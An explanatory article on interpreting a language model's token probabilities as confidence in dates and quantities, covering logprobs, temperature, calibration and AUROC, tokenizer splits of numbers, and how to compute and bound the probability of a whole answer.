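# Reading a Language Model's Confidence in Dates and Quantities from Its Token Probabilities

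## What a token probability is and what it would mean to trust one

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a unit of text such as a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for each token it writes, and some companies let programmers see these probabilities. They are tempting to use for checking dates and quantities, because a number is usually either right or wrong, and a wrong year looks no different from a right one.

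Suppose someone asks a model when people first landed on the Moon. The model writes "1969", and the software reports a probability of 0.9 for that token. (Many models split a year into several tokens, but treat it as one for now.) According to OpenAI's guide *Using logprobs* (2023), such a number measures certainty in the choice, not whether the choice is correct. In one of the guide's examples, a model has to output True or False, depending on whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace holds enough information to answer a question. The probability of the model's verdict exceeds 99% even for two questions that the article covers only in part. Still, a common reading of the 0.9 is that the year is 90% likely to be right, and *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google guide for developers, calls these figures "a direct measure of the model's confidence".

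### Tokens, logprobs and temperature

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a number between 0 and 1 for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. Each number estimates how likely that token is to follow the text so far, so the same year can have very different probabilities after a question and in the middle of a sentence. After "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in", a simplified distribution might give 0.90 to "1969", 0.06 to "July" and 0.04 to "1968".

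Software writes text by drawing one token at random, weighted by probability, adding it to the sequence and running the model again. The reader sees only the tokens drawn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. The three different answers suggest that the probability was spread over many dates, which a single answer would not have shown.

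Software usually reports a token's probability as a logprob, its natural logarithm, because the product of many probabilities can be too small for a computer to store. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each already have a joint probability of about 0.000014, and longer texts have much smaller ones. Keeling and Street point out that the logarithms of these products stay manageable, and in this example the logarithm is about −11.2.

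A logprob is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the logprob gives the probability. In an example from OpenAI, a model sorts a headline about a tennis player in an orchestra into a news category. The logprob for "Art" is −0.0281. For a number x this close to zero, e^x is nearly 1 + x + x²/2, so the probability is 1 − 0.0281 + 0.0004 = 0.9723, or 97.2%. The logprob for "Sports" is −4.278, so the probability is e^−4 × e^−0.278 ≈ 0.0183 × 0.757 = 0.0139, or 1.4%. The 0.9 probability for "1969" would appear as a logprob of −0.105.

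One setting changes all these numbers while the model itself stays the same. Before the last step of its computation the model has a raw score x, or logit, for each token, and it turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T)

where T is the temperature, which the user can choose. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the probabilities alone are enough to redo the calculation: raise each one to the power 1/T and divide by the new total. At T = 2 the three Moon-landing tokens go from 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 to 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. At T = 0.5 they go to 0.99, 0.004 and 0.002. The order never changes, but a bare 0.9 means little unless one knows the temperature behind it. Keeling and Street argue that one value is not arbitrary, namely the one in use during training, typically T = 1, because training adjusted the probabilities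 at that setting.

### Base and post-trained models

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. A post-trained model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions, please human raters or solve tasks. The chatbots that most people use are post-trained.

*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains why the stages of training should affect a model's probabilities. The first stage rewards a distribution that resembles the training text, while later stages often reward a good response. If a model earns a point for each correct year and nothing otherwise, its best strategy is to put all its probability on the most likely year, even if that year has only a 60% chance of being right.

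A model's probabilities can therefore change a good deal while its knowledge hardly changes. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice questions from a set of exams, and the post-trained model averaged 74.0%. But Kalai and Vempala note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy less closely after post-training.

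### Text, confidence and accuracy

The 0.9 on "1969" is the probability that this piece of text comes next. That is different from the model's confidence that the year is true and from how often the years it writes are correct, though the three are easy to confuse.

The probability a model gives to text depends on wording as well as fact. In the simplified distribution above, the 0.06 on "July" is not evidence against 1969, since a sentence can name the month first. The probability also depends on what people leave out. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

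Confidence is an estimate of the chance that an answer is right. Keeling and Street find it unsettled whether a language model has such estimates in the sense that a person has degrees of belief. They add that output probabilities attach to tokens, which are pieces of syntax, whereas a degree of belief attaches to a proposition. That dispute can stay open here, because a confidence score need only be a number between 0 and 1 that someone attaches to an answer as an estimate of its chance of being right. The token probability is one candidate for this score, and a percentage that the model writes out as text is another.

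Wagner and Abend think the token probability is a bad measure of a model's confidence. In their example, two models are asked when Mark Bils was born. One answers "March 22, 1958" without qualification, and the other gives the same date but expresses uncertainty. If the aim is accuracy, both models should produce that date every time, as long as no other date is likelier. The probability of the date would then be close to 1 in both cases, regardless of confidence. This problem is worst for post-trained models, but it can also affect a base model that has to complete a question. Much of the text that answers questions comes from people who each give their single best guess, and a model that imitates them well will concentrate its probability in the same way.

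A single year either matches the facts or doesn't, so one answer can't show whether a claim of "90% likely" was accurate. Testing the claim requires taking all the years that received a score near 0.9 and checking whether about 90% of them are right.

### Why probability might track truth

One reason to use the token probability anyway is how a base model learns. At each position in the training text, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model to lower it. Suppose 90 of 100 passages continue a certain sentence with "1969" and ten, by mistake, with "1968". A model that gives "1969" the probability q and "1968" the rest has an average penalty of −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q). This is 0.47 at q = 0.99 and 0.44 at q = 0.7. The minimum is 0.33, at q = 0.9, so the model does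 best when it matches the frequencies in the text. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the general result that the expected loss is lowest only when the model recovers the true distribution of outcomes.

Token probabilities describe text, but we can relate them to truth by pooling many questions. The pool contains every place where the model gives some year a probability of 0.9, including years for which it has little evidence. If the model's probabilities match new passages as well as old ones, the favoured year appears in 90% of those places. If the passages are also correct, the year is right 90% of the time.

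No real model recovers the true distribution, but the argument for calibration needs only a weaker assumption. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that training should remove miscalibration that is easy to correct. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its favoured answer has a probability of 70%. Taking some probability off the favoured answer in all such cases would lower the loss, so training should already have made that correction. Kalai and colleagues argue similarly that a model has not reached even a local minimum if its loss would fall when all its probabilities above a certain threshold were multiplied by a common factor and the total rescaled to 1. Their condition concerns a single threshold, so it does not guarantee calibration at every level of probability. The argument of Nakkiran and colleagues requires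 the model to be able to predict, before it writes anything, how its probability will be spread across the possible answers. That seems fairly easy for a bare year, and much harder when the model first reasons at length.

The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The text is mostly correct about the fact in question. Kalai and colleagues note that base models may reproduce the errors in their training data.
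- The competing tokens are competing answers. Where a fact has many possible wordings, Kalai and Vempala think that calibrated token probabilities mean rather little.
- The question resembles the text on which the model learned.
- The probabilities are those that cross-entropy training produced, at temperature 1. Nakkiran and colleagues see no reason to expect a match in models with other kinds of post-training, though their theory does not rule one out.

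Even a small share of errors in the text weakens the link between a token's probability and the chance that the token is correct. In the example with the ten slips, the model gives 0.9 to a year that is certainly right. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a vote. If many independent judges answer a question and their mistakes are random, the majority is right more often than its share of the vote suggests.

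### Calibration and ranking in ten answers

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, if a calibrated model makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, we expect 80 to be right. The ten answers below are invented, and each one's confidence score is the probability of the whole year.

| Event | Model's year | Correct year | Confidence |
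|---|---|---|---|
| First Moon landing | 1969 | 1969 | 0.99 |
| Fall of the Berlin Wall | 1989 | 1989 | 0.98 |
| Battle of Hastings | 1066 | 1066 | 0.97 |
| Great Fire of London | 1666 | 1666 | 0.95 |
| Battle of Lepanto | 1572 | 1571 | 0.93 |
| Opening of the Suez Canal | 1869 | 1869 | 0.91 |
| Treaty of Nerchinsk | 1698 | 1689 | 0.89 |
| Battle of Manzikert | 1072 | 1071 | 0.87 |
| Treaty of Tordesillas | 1492 | 1494 | 0.86 |
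| Treaty of Nystad | 1712 | 1721 | 0.85 |

The average confidence is 0.92, but only five of the ten years are right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures this kind of gap. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

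With bins of width 0.1, six answers fall between 0.9 and 1. Their average confidence is 0.955 and their accuracy is 0.833 (five of six), so the gap is 0.122. The other four fall between 0.8 and 0.9. Their average confidence is 0.868 and none are right, so the gap is 0.868. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.122 + 0.4 × 0.868 = 0.42, which is very bad.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is a perfect ranking. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except one, in which the Suez Canal (right,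 0.91) scores below Lepanto (wrong, 0.93). The AUROC is therefore 24/25, or 0.96.

So this score separates right years from wrong ones almost perfectly, but anyone who read it as the probability of being right would expect about nine right answers and get five. Someone who had checked these ten answers could still use the score by accepting later answers only above 0.94 and looking up the rest. That cutoff would come from the checking, not from any meaning 0.94 has by itself.

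Confidence scores can also be perfectly calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. If all ten answers have a confidence of 0.5, the ECE is zero, but the AUROC, with ties counted as half a win, is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Kalai and Vempala describe a weather forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

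Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep its AUROC. Subtracting 0.42 from every score in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.96 and lowers the average confidence to 0.50, equal to the accuracy. The ECE drops to 0.26 with bins of width 0.1 but would be zero with a single bin, which illustrates why Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call ECE sensitive to the choice of bins. Changing the temperature can change the AUROC when there are more than two candidate years, because it keeps their order within each question but can change which question has the higher top score.

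For most current models, users cannot simply look up how to interpret a token probability of 0.9. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model families and releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of the reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration.

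## Computing the probability of a whole date or quantity

Each score in the table of ten events was the probability of a whole year. Software reports probabilities for individual tokens, so the user has to calculate the probability of a whole year or height from them. This takes five steps: checking that the model returns logprobs, seeing how it divides the number into tokens, multiplying the token probabilities, including the token that ends the number, and adding the probabilities of different ways of writing the same answer.

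### Checking whether the model returns logprobs

By late 2026, the leading commercial models had mostly stopped returning logprobs. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, developers who switch to GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, must omit the logprob settings from their requests. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the same restriction for GPT-6 Astra, the company's top model in September.

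According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, other models in the GPT-6 family accept the settings only if the developer sets "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have this option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The rule goes back at least to the previous generation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* limits logprobs on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to requests with reasoning switched off, and the original GPT-5 models return an error when a developer requests logprobs.

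A score from a model with reasoning off applies only to the answer the model gives without reasoning. If the same model reasons first and then writes a different year, the score can't be used to check that year.

Google also stopped returning logprobs from its newer models. In July 2025 Dong showed developers how to request them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Later J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, told Google's developer forum that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned none, while 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs and that this was intentional. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but it fits an error message quoted in another thread on that forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* The message, which described logprobs as "not supported for this model", appeared for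 two preview models that had returned them until that day. Another post in the thread reports that logprobs had stopped working on Gemini 2.5 as well, so a tool that depends on them can break without notice.

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, whose developers publish its parameters, and read the probability of every token in its vocabulary. They can also compute the probability of a string that the model did not write, which commercial services often don't allow. *LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) used six open models from the Llama and Mixtral families.

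| Models | Logprobs in late 2026 | Alternatives at each position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Up to 20 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off | Up to 20, with reported errors |
| Gemini 3.X | No, according to a forum reply | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with one report of an interruption | Up to 20 |
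| Open-weight models | Yes | The whole vocabulary |

The last column covers the alternative tokens that the model could have written. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* sets a maximum of 20 per position, though the software may return fewer. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user got up to five alternatives from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when the user requested more than one. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but an error from its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini.

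Sometimes a request succeeds but returns no logprobs. A user in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* received an empty list whenever they turned on structured outputs, a feature that forces the answer into a fixed data format. This is a problem because a fixed format is the obvious way to get a bare number. A reply in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response* confirms that OpenAI's software can leave the field empty even when the developer has requested logprobs. A program must treat an empty field as missing data, not as a probability of zero. To check any hosted model, including Anthropic's Claude, a developer can request logprobs for a short question and see whether the response contains numbers, an error or an empty field.

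### How the tokenizer splits a number

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and different models have different tokenizers. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) compares how different tokenizers cut "10271606", which is 27 October 1606 written with the month first and no separators.

| Tokenizer | Tokens |
|---|---|
| OLMo | 10, 27, 16, 06 |
| Llama 3, GPT-4o | 102, 716, 06 |
| GPT-3 | 1027, 16, 06 |
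| Qwen, Gemma | 1, 0, 2, 7, 1, 6, 0, 6 |

The token "716" in the second row contains the last digit of the day and the first two digits of the year. A year on its own splits more simply. A tokenizer that groups up to three digits splits 1969 into "196" and "9", and one that works digit by digit splits it into four tokens. GPT-3's tokenizer has some four-digit tokens, such as "1027", so a whole year can fit into one. Software that returns logprobs lists each token next to its probability, so the output shows how the number was split.

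Bhatia and colleagues wanted to know whether bad splits make models worse at handling dates. They defined a date fragmentation ratio, which compares the tokenizer's output with a clean division into year, month and day:

F = 0.10 × split + 0.10 × delimiter + 0.05 × (N − N_b) + 0.30 × θ

"Split" is 1 if the tokenizer cuts through a year, month or day, and "delimiter" is 1 if it loses a separator such as a slash. N is the number of tokens, and N_b is the number in the clean division. θ measures how far the two sets differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Llama 3 divides 10271606 into three tokens, as many as the clean division (10, 27, 1606), but none match. Its ratio is therefore 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

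The average over many dates was 0.15 for OLMo, 0.29 for Llama 3, 0.55 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama 2. The split can also depend on when the date falls. GPT-3's ratio was 0.17 for dates before 2000 and 0.06 for dates from 2010 to 2025.

Bhatia and colleagues then gave models 6,500 questions about dates. Some asked which team a footballer played for on a certain day, some whether two differently written dates were the same, and some what date fell 10,000 days before another. Heavy fragmentation was correlated with accuracy drops of up to 10 percentage points on uncommon dates, such as historical and future ones. The correlation does not always hold between models. Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) averaged 57% over the three tasks and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) averaged 50%, although Qwen's tokenizer fragments dates much more.

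A follow-up weakens the case against splitting digits, at least in English. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on 15,000 questions in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. In languages with plenty of training text, models often handled dates well even when they were split into single digits. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which splits 2034 into four tokens, got 64% of the English questions right, compared with 54% for GPT-4o. The best predictor of success in those languages was how well a linear formula could recover the date from the model's internal activations. In languages with little training text, how much the tokenizer fragmented the date was the stronger predictor. In Hausa, one of these languages, Gemma's tokenizer splits even the month name "Oktoba" into three tokens.

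Both studies measure temporal reasoning, not confidence. A model that is bad at counting back 10,000 days may still give sensible probabilities for the year of a battle. The split into tokens matters for the calculation that follows because it determines how many probabilities there are to multiply.

### Multiplying the token probabilities

Suppose the tokenizer divides 1969 into "196" and "9". After the question, the model gives "196" a probability of 0.90. After the question and "196", it gives "9" a probability of 0.70. The sequence probability, which is the product of the token probabilities of one exact string, is

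P("1969") = P("196") × P("9" after "196") = 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63

With logprobs, one adds instead of multiplying. The sum here is −0.105 − 0.357 = −0.462, and e^−0.462 = 0.63. Each token's probability is already conditional on the earlier tokens, so multiplying does not assume that the parts of the number are independent.

A second model generates the year one digit at a time, with probabilities of 0.999, 0.995, 0.905 and 0.70. The product is again 0.63. The first three probabilities multiply to 0.90, which the first model gave to "196" as a single token, so the two models assign the same probabilities to both the decade and the year.

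Many people prefer an average to a product, because each extra token shrinks the product, which penalises long answers for their length. Dong, for instance, suggests using an answer's average logprob as a "confidence" score when a model answers from retrieved documents. Raising e to that average gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities (the square root of the product for two tokens, the fourth root for four). This is called the length-normalised probability, although it is not the probability of the string.

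| How the tokenizer splits 1969 | Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Length-normalised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| "196", "9" | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| "1", "9", "6", "9" | 0.999, 0.995, 0.905, 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

Length normalisation gives the same total probability a higher score when the tokenizer splits the text into more tokens. Dong gives 90% as an example of a threshold for accepting a model's classification. If a developer applied that threshold to length-normalised years, the score of 0.89 would fall just short, even though the model puts 37% of the probability on other text.

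Averaging over a whole sentence makes this worse. If a sentence has eight easy tokens at 0.99 each and a two-token year with a joint probability of 0.63, its length-normalised probability is (0.99⁸ × 0.63)^(1/10) = 0.95, which obscures almost all the doubt about the year. A score for the number should use only the number's own tokens.

Length-normalised scores for competing answers need not add up to 1 either. If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.25 after "196", then 1968 has a sequence probability of 0.225 and a length-normalised score of 0.47. Adding the 0.79 for 1969 already gives 1.26.

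Taking the root does less harm when all the answers have the same number of tokens, as four-digit years do in a model that tokenizes each digit separately. The fourth root keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change and only calibration gets worse. But roots of different degrees can misorder the scores when years are compared with eight-digit populations, or when the tokenizer keeps some years whole and splits others.

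The first token's probability is enough for a label such as True or False, which is usually a single token, but it can be a badly misleading measure of confidence in a year. In the digit-by-digit model, the first token has a probability of 0.999, but it only determines that the year starts with 1. In the other model, the first token determines the decade. If a model's probability is split between 1968 and 1969, it can assign "196" a probability close to 1, with the uncertainty appearing only in the last digit. A split between 1969 and 1970 appears in the first token, because the model must choose between "196" and "197". The last token's probability is no better on its own, since the 0.70 is conditional on the decade.

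The most likely number may not start with the most likely first token. Suppose a model gives "196" a probability of 0.55 and "197" a probability of 0.45. After "196", the most likely last digit has a probability of only 0.20. After "197", the digit "2" has a probability of 0.90. Software that always picks the most likely next token will write a year in the 1960s with a sequence probability of 0.11, even though 1972 has a sequence probability of about 0.41.

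### Including the end of the number

Strictly, the 0.63 is the probability that the answer begins with "1969". This rarely matters much for years, because the number usually ends after four digits. An exception is a round year such as 1960, which an "s" may turn into a decade.

Leaving out the probability that the number ends can greatly overstate a model's confidence in a quantity. Suppose a digit-by-digit model is asked how many ships are in a fleet. It gives "1" a probability of 0.80 and then "2" a probability of 0.75, so the product for "12" is 0.60. After "12", it gives a probability of 0.50 to ending the number, 0.40 to the digit "0" and 0.10 to other digits. The probability of exactly 12 ships is therefore 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, half the figure obtained by stopping at the second digit. The probability of a number that begins with 120, including 120 itself, is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24.

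Requeima and colleagues ran into this problem when they used language models to predict numerical data, such as weather measurements, from earlier values. They put the same end marker after every number in the prompt, so that the model would continue the pattern, and included the marker in the product:

P(12) = P("1") × P("2" after "1") × P(end marker after "12")

Without the last factor, the result would also count the numbers from 120 up to 130, from 1,200 up to 1,300 and so on. A line break worked well as the marker.

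In ordinary prose, a number can end with a space, a bracket, a unit or the end of the message, so the factor for the number ending is the total probability of all of these. Some characters are ambiguous, because after "12" a full stop may end the sentence or begin the decimal part of 12.5, a comma may lead to 12,000, and a space may come before "million". The user then has to look at one more token, or avoid the problem by asking for the number alone on a line. Rewording the question can change the probabilities, so all questions in a comparison should have the same instructions.

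With larger tokens, the same problem occurs in longer numbers. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes has separate tokens for "12" and "120", so the two can't be confused. But "120" may still be the start of 1204, and "196" may be a complete number or the first part of 1969.

Leaving the end of the number open is sometimes useful when an answer only has to be nearly right. Every number from 1.0 to just below 1.1 begins with "1.0", so the product for those three characters approximates the probability of the whole interval. Requeima and colleagues note that such products don't always equal the model's probability for an interval. For example, an answer that ends after "12" does not cover 12.4. In their comparisons, though, the computed distribution closely matched the numbers the models produced when sampled repeatedly.

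### Adding up equivalent forms

A sequence probability is the probability of one exact string, but most numbers can be written in several ways. The answer probability is the sum of the probabilities of all strings that state the same number. Suppose a model has to give the height of a 1,611-metre mountain and assigns the following probabilities.

| String | Sequence probability |
|---|---|
| 1,611 m | 0.28 |
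| 1611 metres | 0.17 |
| 1,611 metres | 0.09 |
| 1611 m | 0.06 |
| 1,614 m | 0.12 |
| 5,285 feet | 0.05 |
| Everything else | 0.23 |

The most likely string has a probability of only 0.28, but the first four all state the same height, and their probabilities add up to 0.60. The remaining doubt about the height is at most 0.40, because some of the strings in "everything else" may also state it correctly. Whether to count the figure in feet is a matter of judgement. It converts to 1,610.9 metres, which is correct to the nearest metre, and counting it would raise the total to 0.65. The user should settle such rules before looking at the scores, to avoid gradually favouring rules that make the model look good.

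Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, uses a medical example to argue for adding the probabilities of phrases that mean the same thing. A model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After the prompt is reworded without adding information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The more probable phrase changes, but the total for their shared meaning stays at 0.60. Dixon also keeps a separate entry for text that fits none of the listed meanings, as in the last row of the table above. Without this entry, the user might ignore that text and rescale the other probabilities to sum to 1, which would make the listed answers look more certain than they are.

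Dates have even more forms. In their English questions, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) wrote a single day as "2023-07-03", "03/07/2023", "03 July 2023" and "3rd of July 2023", and they added dates in the Islamic and Chinese lunar calendars for other languages. Dates with the month spelled out are easy to match, but "03/07/2023" means 3 July to a British reader and 7 March to an American one. Whether two answers are equivalent also depends on the question. "20 July 1969" and "1969" are equivalent if someone asked for the year of the first Moon landing, but not if they asked for the day.

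The strings in the sum must not overlap. The probability that the answer is 1611 followed by anything except another digit already includes "1611 m" and "1611 metres", so adding them would count them twice. It also includes "1611 feet", which is a wrong answer. The cleanest solution is to specify the unit in the question and score only the number. Otherwise, the user has to score each string through the end of its unit.

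A model that normally writes 1969 as the tokens "196" and "9" could in principle write it as "19" and "69". Both splits produce the same year, so the answer probability should include both. A model usually gives very little probability to splits that its tokenizer does not produce, but one can add them if they appear among the alternatives.

Summing the probabilities of equivalent forms removes differences in wording, but the result is still a probability of text. In Dixon's same medical case, urgent language has a probability of 0.60, which a correction fitted to other cases might convert to a 0.51 probability that the patient's condition is urgent.

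### Reporting the unseen probability

With an open-weight model, a user can in principle compute the probabilities of as many of these strings as the sum requires. A commercial service shows probabilities for at most 20 tokens at each position, and only for the output the model generated, so the user can only put bounds on the answer's probability.

Suppose a service returns these figures for the Moon landing, where the model wrote "196" and then "9":

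| Position | Listed tokens | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| First token | "196" 0.90, "July" 0.05, "197" 0.02, "195" 0.01 | 0.02 |
| After "196" | "9" 0.70, "8" 0.20, "7" 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the number is almost sure to end after four digits, the probability of 1969 is at least 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. It could be higher because an answer that begins with "July" may well go on to 1969, but the service does not return probabilities for what would have followed "July", since the model did not write it. The unseen 0.02 may also include words such as "In" or "The" that open a sentence with the same year. If all these answers gave 1969, the total would be 0.63 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.70. The unseen tokens after "196" do not affect this upper limit, because they lead to other years.

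We should therefore report the answer probability as 0.63 to 0.70. If the service had returned only the tokens that the model wrote, without alternatives, the upper limit would be 0.63 + 0.10 = 0.73. The list also gives us only bounds on the probabilities of other answers. The probability of 1968 is at least 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. For 1970, we know only that the probability of a bare "1970" is at most 0.02, the probability of "197".

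How much probability the list leaves out depends on the tokenizer. If the model writes numbers one digit at a time, a list of 20 tokens has room for all ten digits and the likeliest punctuation. A tokenizer with three-digit tokens has 900 of them from "100" to "999". A model with no information about a quantity might spread its probability evenly over these, and the 20 visible tokens would hold only 2.2% of the total. Real distributions are less even, but the list still tends to leave out more probability when the model is more uncertain. In the even case, rescaling the visible tokens to add up to 1 would be a serious mistake, because it would raise the probability of each visible number from 0.11% to 5%.

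## Why a model is confident about some years and uncertain about others

The probability of a whole year is a product, and its separate factors show where the doubt lies. Here is a short passage with five years in it:

> The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 and ended in 1648. France agreed to pay for Sweden's army in the Treaty of Bärwalde in 1631. Hercule de Charnacé, who negotiated for France, was born in 1588. The treaty of 1631 was to run for five years.

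Suppose someone gives this text to a small base model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, then looks up the probability the model gives each digit. The figures below are illustrative and assume that a year always follows at these points.

| Year | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1618 (war begins) | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
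| 1648 (war ends) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 1631 (treaty) | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1588 (birth) | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 1631 (repeated) | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.97 |

The war's first year is sharply peaked. No digit falls below 0.98, and all other years together get about 3%.

For the treaty, the model is just as confident about the century and fairly confident about the decade, but it gives the correct last digit a probability of only 0.25. A model with no information about the digit would give each of the ten possibilities 0.10 on average. Most of what the model gets right about 1631 could come from the scoring context, the text before an answer when someone reads the answer's token probabilities. Here a treaty about Sweden's army is mentioned just after a war of 1618 to 1648, so even a reader who had never heard of Bärwalde could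 work out that the treaty very probably dates from those years.

The context helps with Charnacé's birth year too. A man who negotiated a treaty in 1631 was probably between 25 and 70 years old, which puts his birth between 1561 and 1606. This range crosses 1600, so the model is already uncertain at the second digit. It gives the correct year a probability of 0.05, about twice what an even spread over the 46 years would give.

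When 1631 appears again, the model gives it a probability of 0.97, although the passage has added no evidence about the treaty's date. The model can copy the year from earlier in the scoring context. If the passage had dated the treaty to 1632, the model would probably have repeated 1632 with similar confidence. Only the first mention of a year provides much evidence of what the model knows, and averaging over all mentions would give higher scores to texts that repeat years.

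### How a start year narrows down an end year

The end year of the Thirty Years' War, 1648, has a slightly higher probability than the start year, 1618. Without the start year in the context, 1648 might have had a probability of 0.93 instead of 0.99. The start year rules out all earlier years, the war's name gives its length, and many texts print "1618–1648" as a pair.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) measured probabilities for a case where only the first kind of help was available. They gave GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by today's standards, 10,000 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Each sentence used one of 120 nouns for things that can last for some time, such as a war, a dynasty or a pilgrimage. The start years were random, so there was no particular event to recall and no correct answer.

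The probability jumped just after the start year, stayed high for 15 to 20 years and then dropped. On average, the years after the start year had a combined probability 81.7 percentage points higher than that of the start year and all earlier years. The two totals cannot add up to more than 100%, so the later years had between 82% and 91% on average. The start year therefore narrowed the range of likely end years considerably, but not to a single year. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the 15 to 20 years reflect how long such things typically last in the training text.

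Hanna and colleagues also traced this computation in the model. Attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, passed on the last two digits of the start year, and later layers raised the probability of larger numbers. To test this, they gave these heads and layers the real sentence and gave most of the remaining network a sentence whose start year ended in 01. The margin fell only from 0.817 to 0.727. When they swapped the two inputs, it fell to −0.366.

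On their own, these attention heads raised the score of the start year's two digits more than that of any other token in the vocabulary. A model needs to do this to copy a year it has already read, though the experiment did not test repeated years.

### How often a fact appears in training

In the passage about the Thirty Years' War, 1618 was easy to predict mainly because a great many texts state that year and nearly all of them agree. The passage alone can't show this, and it is hard to demonstrate with real events because few researchers can search everything a model was trained on, and famous events also differ from obscure ones in other ways. Several groups have therefore trained models on texts about invented people.

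In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated 100,000 fictional biographies. They drew each birth date at random from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, which makes 67,200 possible dates. Nothing else in a biography indicates the date, so a model must have learned the date to get it right.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted this dataset and followed small models through training. The models first learned which birth dates, universities and employers occur in general. If 200 birth years are equally common, a model at this stage gives each of them a probability of 0.005, whoever the person is. The models then stopped improving for a while, and the length of this pause was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. They learned which date belongs to which person only after the pause.

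This order of learning suggests why a model can be sure of a century and unsure of the last digits. Thousands of texts about other treaties and wars help it place a Franco-Swedish treaty in the seventeenth century, but it depends on texts about that particular treaty to learn the last digit of 1631.

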